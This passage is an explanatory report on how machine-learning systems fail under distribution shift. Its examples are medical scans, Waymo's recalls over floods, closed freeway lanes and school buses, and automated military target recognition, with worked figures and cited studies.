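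This coverage is an average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are clear and 10% are blurred, and the sets contain the correct label for 95% of clear scans and 45% of blurred ones. The overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. At a new hospital where half the scans are blurred, it falls to 70%.

Reweighting can repair this if the shift is a known covariate shift. Each of the n examples gets the weight

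w(x) = (density of x in the new domain) / (density of x in the old domain).

Here a clear scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a blurred one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The cutoff is now the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with the new scan's own weight counted as if its score were above all the others. Blurred scans tend to have high scores, so the cutoff rises, the sets become larger, and coverage returns to at least 90%. A scan of a kind very rare in the old domain can have more than 10% of the total weight by itself. The method then returns every label, which includes the correct one but gives no information about which it is.

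The repair depends on knowing the weights. Developers can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old scans from new ones, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are. No weights will help if the new scans include a kind that never occurred among the old ones, or if the same scan should now get a different label. A set also can't contain the correct answer if that answer isn't on the network's list of labels.

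### Estimating accuracy without labels

Checking a whole batch of inputs is in some ways easier than checking them one by one. For example, a hospital might have thousands of unlabelled scans and want to know how accurate a network would be on them.

A method called average thresholded confidence uses a network's own confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. Suppose the network is right on 90% of familiar scans. The developers find the confidence threshold that 90% of those scans exceed, then count how many new scans exceed it. If 75% do, the estimated accuracy on the new scans is 75%.

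Another method uses agreement between models. When models' accuracies in the old and new domains lie close to a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often lie close to the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels. If the line is

new agreement = 1.2 × old agreement − 30,

with both in percent, a model with 90% accuracy in the old domain should have about 78% in the new one.

A more cautious approach estimates how high the error could plausibly be in the new domain. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a method that trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier in the old domain and disagree with it as much as possible in the new one. If the classifier's old error is 5% and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 20% of new ones, the estimated upper limit on the new error is 5 + 20 − 2 = 23%, plus an allowance for sampling error. This assumes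 that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than the critic does. Mishra and Liu tighten the limit by discouraging disagreement where the two domains overlap. They note that earlier estimators often overestimate accuracy under large shifts, when reliable estimates are most needed.

Such an estimate can be very wrong, as it is for the coloured digits. The best rule for the training data follows colour, with about 94% confidence when shape and colour agree and 65% when they conflict. In training, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 85%. Shape and colour conflict more often in the test domain, so average confidence falls to 74%, but accuracy falls to 10%. Measuring how often two networks agree would be no better, because networks that both follow colour always give the same answer.

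### When the estimates fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimation methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, and measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy in the new domain. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows results for two of the stronger methods on some of the datasets.

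| New domain | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet re-test | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Animals photographed by new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Water birds on land backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Blond men (hair colour) | 0.39 | 0.16 |
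| Women with disease on chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The last three rows come from datasets with a strong spurious correlation, and the test uses the group for which that correlation is most misleading. For example, most blond people in the training photographs are women, so networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. On each of these three datasets, at most one of the ten methods reached a correlation of 0.7.

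Yu and colleagues checked whether testing on a single group was enough to cause the failure. They tested five methods on one class at a time from a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that had no strong spurious correlation. The average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their conclusion that spurious correlations play a key role. Small samples may also have contributed to the failure. The test on blond men had only 180 images, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of almost 4 points.

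A good ranking doesn't make the estimates accurate. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1 with the true accuracies. It could help a hospital choose between networks, but not decide whether the best one was safe to use.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank models without any data from the new domain. They compare a network's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient with its outputs for X-rays of different patients. Their score is

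1 − (average squared difference for the same patient) / (average squared difference for different patients).

If these averages are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. A high score means the outputs depend more on the patient than on incidental differences between images. Across 44 chest X-ray models, the score had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 with performance on three outside collections. On a fourth collection, which tested only for pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31. It was 0.66 when the score was also limited to pneumonia.

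However, ordinary performance on the original X-rays ranked the models about as well. Its correlation averaged 0.727 over the four collections, compared with 0.715 for STAMP. STAMP still added some information, because it partly predicted which models would do better or worse than their original performance suggested. It added more on photographs. Among 27 ImageNet models, its correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.98, and 0.95 after controlling for accuracy on ImageNet. Mahbub and Biswas expect STAMP to fail under concept shift, when the correct labels change, and no score from the old domain alone could reveal that they will.

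### Handing over control

A simple safety rule is to measure how far conditions have shifted and hand control to a person once the shift passes a threshold. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated car that steers by camera. The researchers made the images darker or brighter by adding a constant to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Steering stayed acceptable up to a change of about 40 in either direction. They measured the shift by the overlap between the distributions of pixel values in the current image and a training image. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and the car hands over control if the overlap is 0.40 or less.

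Sikar and Garcez list the overlaps for 20 pairs of images. With no change in brightness, none of the 20 falls below the threshold. With a change of 80, which they consider unsafe, all 40 do, but so do 14 of the 40 with a change of 40, which they consider safe. The rule would hand over control in about a third of the cases where the car could have continued. It would also miss any danger that leaves the brightness unchanged, such as an unfamiliar object in the road.

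False alarms add up quickly because a system makes many decisions. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, it raises about 30 false alarms a minute. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, only about 2% of the alarms are real, and whoever receives them will soon stop paying attention.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the reaction. A car that moves at 30 metres a second and records ten images a second travels 30 metres while it waits for ten images. Consecutive images are also similar, so a harmless shadow that triggers an alarm in one image may trigger alarms in the next nine.

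Waiting for more data does less harm when conditions change slowly. If a shift raises the average alarm score by half a standard deviation, a single image is weak evidence of it, but the average of 100 independent images rises by five standard errors. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tested a shift alarm on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. As evening fell, the aircraft began to fail consistently at about 6:20 pm. The alarm went off 68 minutes earlier, and it raised no false alarms in a test without a shift. One comparison method raised its alarm 65 minutes after consistent failure began.

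*Assured autonomy* (2025) treats the handover rule as something to optimise, weighing delay against false alarms and limiting the workload of the people who take over. In the simplest version, the system hands over when

probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of a handover.

If an error is 100 times as bad as a needless handover, the system should hand over when the chance of error exceeds 1%. This rule requires a reliable estimate of the chance of error in the new conditions, where calibration is often worst. Developers can set a lower threshold to allow for this, but this causes more false alarms. The person must also have time to understand the situation and be able to handle it better than the system. In thick fog, for example, stopping may be safer than handing over to a driver who can't see the road either.

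## How do driverless cars cope with rare conditions?

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its operator limits where and when it drives. Waymo says that within such limits, its robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the cars have repeatedly mishandled a few uncommon situations, such as closed freeway lanes and stopped school buses, even after Waymo changed the software to fix these problems.

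### Drawing a boundary

A robotaxi's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is approved to work, might cover certain streets at speeds up to 45 miles an hour, but not in snow. Testers can sample trips on those streets in permitted weather, and the results give some evidence of how the car will perform on later trips there.

This helps only if the car stays inside the boundary or notices when it has left. Suppose a car makes dangerous errors at a rate r inside the boundary and s outside it. A share e of its miles falls outside, and on a share m of those miles it doesn't notice. If it stops safely whenever it does notice, its overall error rate is

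(1 − e)r + e·m·s.

If a car makes one error per million miles in the conditions it was trained on and 1,000 per million outside them, and 0.1% of its miles are outside, its overall error rate depends on how many of those outside miles it fails to recognize. It makes about 1.1 errors per million miles if it misses a tenth of them and about 2 if it misses them all.

A driverless car may detect a hazard and still not stop for it, as happened during a flood in April 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, publishes manufacturers' reports of defects. According to one of these, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes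 to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, with these restrictions as the interim remedy.

Regulators use the boundary too. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the rules for charging passengers, to approve a new passenger safety plan for an expanded operational design domain. The CPUC (2026) approved the plan in August, nearly seven months later. Expanding the domain also brings in rare conditions that the old boundary kept out. For example, Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Roadworks can appear on freeways overnight.

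### Dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

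Asking a person for help is sensible when one car meets a situation it can't handle, but it works badly when the whole fleet needs help at the same time. If 50 workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 100 requests a minute. If 120 arrive every minute, 1,200 will be waiting after an hour, and the next car will wait 12 minutes. A fallback that relies on people therefore needs enough of them for the worst day, or a way for cars to get out of the road while they wait.

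### Closed freeway lanes

The first freeway failures in Waymo's recall record happened in Phoenix, where one car on April 11, 2026 and five more on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

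In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, every Waymo vehicle able to drive on freeways without a driver. They could stay in service on ordinary streets until they received a software update. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks better. Freeway rides began to resume on June 25, and every car had the update by June 29.

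The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to two recent events in particular. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow or stop all the traffic behind them.

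The DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to exclude freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Human drivers usually remember an officer they can no longer see. Waymo had finished updating its cars for the hand-signal problem by November 6, but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recalls.

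Press counts of the vehicles recalled in November differ. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, which is the whole driverless fleet, while The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, mentions a report of 3,871. The lower number is the June figure, so it may be out of date.

### Did neural networks cause these failures?

The table lists the recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 that concern rare conditions.

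| Recall | Condition | Vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school bus | 3,067 | Cars stopped or slowed, then drove on too early |
| May 2026 | Flooded fast road | 3,791 | A car detected the water but only slowed |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction | 3,871 | Cars missed the closure or gave other hazards priority |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 4,488 | Cars entered the lane and kept driving |
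| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | A car crashed after an officer was hidden from view |

Waymo's public documents don't trace any of these failures to a learned component. In the three recall reports from December to June, the space for describing the cause is blank. Of these failures, the missed ramp signs in Phoenix look most like a network failing on unfamiliar images, but an outdated map or a badly chosen rule could also have caused them. In the flood, detection worked but the response was wrong, and a network may have chosen that response. According to Waymo, the delays in the power cut came from a shortage of human answers.

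NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation, which concerns the school buses. A long-standing feature made Waymo's cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This software could treat a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this and no collisions.

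Neural networks often make predictions of this kind, but the report doesn't specify whether one was used here. Either way, the older feature caused no such trouble until the predictions it relied on changed. An update to one part of a system can create a distribution shift for another part, even if road conditions stay the same.

### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo's safety figures are very good. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company estimates its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Rivers cites a more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury over 25.3 million miles. The insurer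 Swiss Re was involved, but some of the study's researchers worked for Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers needs similar roads and conditions. If a fleet stays out of floods and snow, comparing it with people who drive in both makes the fleet look safer than it is. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable benchmarks. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are rarer. A California State Assembly paper puts Waymo's driving since 2023 at 61.5 million miles. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have less than one over Waymo's distance.

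None of this conflicts with the recalls. Here is an invented example, with injury crashes per million miles:

| Condition | Share of miles | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.9% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Closed lanes | 0.1% | 5 | 50 |
| All driving | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The driverless cars have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, although they are ten times as dangerous in closed lanes. Their overall advantage depends on closed lanes being rare. If closed lanes made up 2% of the miles, the driverless cars would have about 1.15 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.08 for human drivers. A good average on city streets is therefore only partial evidence of how safe a service is when it has just added freeways.

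None of the 24 real closed-lane incidents (13 in the June recall and 11 in the November one) led to a collision, so they don't affect the crash rates. Such incidents could still be dangerous. If one in a hundred injured a road worker, there would be a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) of seeing no injuries in 24 incidents.

### The same mistake in every car

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas if one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may well read them correctly. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a confusing road closure, each with an independent 1% chance of entering it. On average one will enter, and the chance that seven or more do is below one in 10,000. If 100 identical cars pass instead, and there is a 1% chance that their software misreads the closure, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none enter and a 1% chance that all do.

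Real cars approach at different moments and angles, so they fall somewhere between these extremes. A shared fault is still a much likelier explanation for seven cars in one day than bad luck. It can also do a different kind of damage from an isolated failure, because a crew that has dealt with one stray car may not be ready for six more, and a hundred stopped cars can block a district.

Shared software also has a large advantage, since a repair can reach every car. The June update took two weeks, and the school-bus update took 12 days. No campaign could change the habits of thousands of human drivers that quickly. But a release can spread a new fault just as widely. Waymo deployed its August 2025 software broadly in mid-September, and the first known school-bus failure followed on September 22.

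### Repairing one case at a time

The June recall was Waymo's sixth. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) lists earlier recalls over gates and chains, poles, school buses and floods. A long list would show progress if each recall permanently fixed a different problem, because the remaining problems would be increasingly rare.

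Some problems have recurred after a fix. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the school-bus update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had the update. The closed-lane recall came five months after the construction-zone recall.

The 11 incidents in the 40 days to November 9 show that the June update didn't solve the whole problem, though it may still have helped. There were 13 incidents in April and May, but we can't compare the failure rates without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period. If they met three times as many in the autumn, the rate fell. Cones, ramp signs and a line of police cars look very different, yet all mean that the road ahead is closed. Software that learns or lists these cues one by one can miss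 a new variation, while a driver who understands why lanes close can often work out what it means.

Until the software handles such variations, limiting where the cars drive is the safer fix, and Waymo has done this for both floods and freeways. The company loses journeys as a result, and the limits don't help with hazards such as school buses, which can turn up on almost any street. To prepare for those hazards, Waymo could test each update on kinds of encounter that its engineers had set aside while writing it, such as a closure marked only by parked trucks.

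## How reliable is automated target recognition in unfamiliar conditions?

Automated target recognition software finds and identifies military objects, such as tanks or missile launchers, in images from cameras, heat sensors or radar. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental recogniser. It first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The recogniser was right about 25% of the time, Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, but Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

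These figures come from an official's remarks, and the Air Force published no data to support them. The official didn't specify how many images the test used, or whether 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of alarms that were correct. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change lowered accuracy. If 90% was the recogniser's average confidence, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 65 percentage points. Published studies have since found losses of accuracy as large as this one, and some separate the causes.

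### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles. In the standard test, networks train on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15°. They now score about 99%.

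In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out a large square containing the vehicle in every MSTAR training and test image, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide at the edges. A modern image network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. MSTAR's training and test images share the same background, so a network can learn which patch of ground goes with which vehicle. Other researchers had warned of this problem by 2005.

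Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, introduced a larger collection with 40 civilian vehicles in five kinds of surroundings. They tested ten recognition methods after changing one condition at a time. The table gives the best accuracy any method reached. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| What changed between training and testing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
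| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Viewing angle, from 15° below the horizontal to 30° | 63.2% |
| Viewing angle, from 15° below the horizontal to 60° | 21.3% |
| Surroundings, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% |

No single method achieved all these scores. The tests with changed conditions also used fewer training images than the test without a change, but this can't explain the worst results, because the tests of polarisation and viewing angle both used 24,361 training images and only the change of angle led to very poor results. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also consider radar recognition still difficult to use in the real world.

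Shaya tested a network trained on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those places, but only 22.8% of the time in city, factory and woodland scenes. The network's reliance on the background explains only a small part of this drop. When Shaya removed the background from the training and test images, accuracy in the new surroundings rose to 30.8%, recovering 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. The vehicles also look different in the new places. Liu and colleagues explain that buildings and trees can hide a vehicle from the radar, and that echoes from a nearby tree can overlap the vehicle in the image.

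Pretraining on radar images did not help much. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more than a network pretrained on photographs. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, but 16.8% on full images in the new surroundings. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of the same type of photograph-trained network in the new surroundings, at 19.5% to 16.5%, so the ranking depends on training details. Both networks did badly in both studies.

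### Gaps in the reference library

The angle of view is easier to study because it can be measured in degrees. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle and varied the angles those images came from. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images close to the test angle. More angles might help if the number of images also increased.

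Armies keep reference libraries of vehicle images, which often cover some vehicles better than others. Shaya imitated such a library by giving thirty types of vehicle training images from both 15° and 60°, and the other ten only images from 15°. When tested on images from 60°, the network recognized the ten incomplete types only 9.0% of the time. Accuracy had been 22.4% when no vehicle had training images from 60°, so adding those images for some vehicles made recognition of the others worse.

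The network labeled 89.5% of the images of incomplete types as one of the 30 complete types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate steep views with the 30 vehicles it had seen from that angle. It correctly identified 68.6% of the images of those 30, so a test that used only them would have made the system look far better than it was. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, although the study counted labels and did not measure confidence.

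This kind of gap could be dangerous in war. If a library has steep views of tanks but not of tractors, a network may tend to mistake a tractor seen from a steep angle for a tank. Shaya proposes a safeguard that uses the known position of the sensor. The system would compare the angle of each new image with that of the nearest library image of every candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large. This check would not detect an unfamiliar landscape, because there is no comparable measure of how much a landscape differs from those in the library.

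### Cameras in the air

Detectors that use camera images show similar losses in accuracy. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three drone datasets. They measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes around them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 63.3 on other images from the same datasets, 50.8 on a similar new dataset, and 25.6 on a dataset filmed from only 5 to 20 metres above the ground.

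Detectors trained with real infrared images from the new datasets scored 67.5 and 52.3. The low-altitude footage therefore seems somewhat harder even with suitable training, but most of the earlier detector's drop in score there came from never having trained on such images.

Armies may have colour photographs of a region but no infrared ones. Eker and colleagues used an image generator to turn colour photographs from the new datasets into artificial infrared images, and added these and greyscale copies to the training data. The scores rose to 62.4 and 40.2, gains of about 70% and 55% of those from real infrared images. This is domain adaptation, since it requires labelled photographs from the new domain. The method can also make the detector worse than before, as happened when one generator moved the vehicles slightly and the labels no longer matched.

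*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success with ordinary aerial photographs. Detectors trained on photographs of New Zealand had an average precision of 53% to 63% in Utah. Adding artificial images of Utah raised this to between 69% and 75%. The method also required real photographs of Utah, but these only had to be labeled as containing a vehicle or not.

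Public models trained on civilian images are a poor substitute for models trained on military data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), researchers from European defence firms and institutes tested eight families of detector on new footage from France and Norway, which included tanks and other armoured vehicles, some behind trees or in the rain. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify the type of vehicle, but the best average precision was 29.3%. On small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

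Further training on civilian drone footage improved the detectors' results on images taken from the air but worsened their results on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is "still crucial". Their conclusion is probably reasonable, but they did not train a model on such images for comparison. The scores also make some detections look worse than they were. A box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a poor match, though finding the tank would matter more to a commander.

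Changes in viewing angle also make recognition from video less reliable. In *UAV-OVO* (2026), a test with 155 kinds of human action filmed from drones, networks trained on footage from shallow angles did clearly worse on steep ones.

Weather is another common change. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of CLIP on photographs of 18 military vehicles. Without training on military images, one version was right 55.6% of the time. Training only its last layer on 16 photographs of each vehicle raised its accuracy to 88.0%. The researchers then covered between 0% and 100% of each photograph with simulated snow. Averaged over all amounts of snow, the original model kept 54% of its clear-weather accuracy, while the trained one kept 36%.

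By this measure, training made the model less robust, because it kept an average of 36% of its accuracy in snow, compared with 54% before training. But training also raised its accuracy without snow from 55.6% to 88.0%, so the trained model was still slightly more accurate in snow, averaging 31.7% compared with 30.0%. A commander choosing between the two would have little reason to prefer the one that lost less accuracy.

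### Why war makes the shift worse

An army can't photograph an opponent's missile launchers from every side whenever it likes, whereas a driverless car company that needs more pictures of pedestrians can send out more cars. Military images tend to come from one viewpoint, such as overhead, according to Defense One's article. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, but Shaya notes that simulated radar images still differ from real ones.

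An army may not know where it will fight next. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each round of testing and adjustment can fit the weapon more closely to European conditions, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included them. Fighting also changes how the battlefield looks. Smoke hides parts of vehicles, shelling turns buildings into rubble, and burnt-out tanks partly resemble working ones.

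Opponents also change their equipment and behaviour to avoid attack. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate without published data, but it fits the earlier point that a deliberately chosen change can harm a classifier far more than a random one. Soldiers can find such a change without knowing how the software works, by noticing which vehicles survive and hiding the others in the same way.

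Strikes can make a recogniser less useful even if nobody adapts, because they mostly remove the kind of target it is good at finding. Suppose an opponent has 80 tanks in the open, where the recogniser finds 95%, and 20 under camouflage, where it finds 20%. It finds 80 of the 100 tanks. If an army destroys those 80, 4 tanks remain in the open and 16 under camouflage. At the same rates, the recogniser will find only about 7 of these 20, or 35%.

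### When targets are rare

Even if a recogniser's accuracy never changes, most of its alerts can be false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. The table shows the results for 20,000 objects.

| Share of objects that are targets | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 9,500 | 200 | 98% |
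| One in 10 | 1,900 | 360 | 84% |
| One in 200 | 95 | 398 | 19% |

A test set often contains about as many targets as other objects, because testers want to study targets. A road through a town may have one military vehicle among 200. If a recogniser wrongly flags 2% of other objects and is right in 98% of its alerts during the test, it would be right in only 19% on the road. This change in the proportion of targets is called label shift. To get back to 98% on the road, the recogniser would have to flag only about 0.01% of other objects.

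When images differ from those a recogniser was trained on, a smaller share of its alerts are right. Suppose it finds only 60% of targets in a new region and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. If one object in 200 is a target, fewer than 6% of its alerts will be right.

Having a person check the alerts helps, but how much depends on how often that person makes mistakes. Suppose an analyst approves 95% of the correct alerts on the road and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 90 correct alerts and 40 false ones remain, so 69% of the approved alerts are right. If the analyst has little time, sees the same blurred image and rejects only half of the false alerts, 31% of the approved alerts are right. Human approval is therefore a stronger safeguard when the person has other information, such as a second sensor or a report from someone nearby.

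### How armies use recognition now

In most reported uses, people still make the final decision. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes American military AI as mostly narrow software that helps people process information, and reports that drones still need a lot of pilot involvement. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's drones have partial autonomy, but that human oversight remains critical in decisions about whether to attack. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

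Ukrainian developers also train their models on footage from the front. This makes the training data more like the conditions of use, but the footage becomes dated as both sides change their methods. It may also show more of the targets that earlier drones found than of those they missed.

Another safeguard is for a person to mark on a map the only area where a drone may strike. Like a driverless car's operational design domain, this boundary limits the conditions the software has to handle. It can also make targets a larger share of what the drone sees. If a boundary around a military position raises that share from one in 200 to one in 10, the proportion of correct alerts from the recogniser in the table rises from 19% to 84%, with no change to the software. The benefit depends on the boundary being correct and on civilians staying outside it.

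The best-known American targeting system is Maven, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. Military Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The Military Times article gives no human figure for those conditions, and the software may have improved since 2024.

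Larger models might handle unfamiliar situations better, but they are hard to run on a drone. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that general-purpose models don't yet match human drone operators. The most capable models are too slow for many tasks and have not been shown to work reliably in variable conditions. Models small enough to respond quickly can't handle many complex decisions. A drone could send its images to a large model elsewhere, but an opponent may jam the connection.

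GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. A model that fits on a drone may still be unreliable in combat, so GovAI advises the American military to keep training large numbers of pilots. It also recommends testing whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions.

### A wrong target without a recognition error

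On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck a school in Minab, in the south of the country. Military Times reported that at least 168 people died. The school's building was once inside a military compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. People briefed on early findings told CNN that the US military had based the target's coordinates on outdated intelligence.

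If that account is right, the strike had a different cause from the failures described so far. In a recognition error, software mislabels a current image, for example by identifying a school as a military building. With outdated intelligence, a missile can hit exactly the point it was given, but the label for that place is old. Better image recognition helps in such a case only if someone uses it to recheck the target before the strike.

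Maven was in use during the campaign, but it isn't publicly known whether it suggested this target or whether a person checked the information. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon both questions in March 2026, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. The strike therefore doesn't show how accurately software recognises targets.

### What American policy asks for

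Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, although the department can waive the review when a military need is urgent.

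The directive also requires realistic tests, including tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or get the operator's input if it can't. These requirements address many of the problems in this section, but they set no minimum accuracy. Officials have to decide what counts as a realistic test and how many errors are acceptable.

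The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives government test teams more detailed advice. It acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can change the output, people can't easily inspect how a model works, and developers often change the system during testing. Testers therefore can't safely generalise from a few results.

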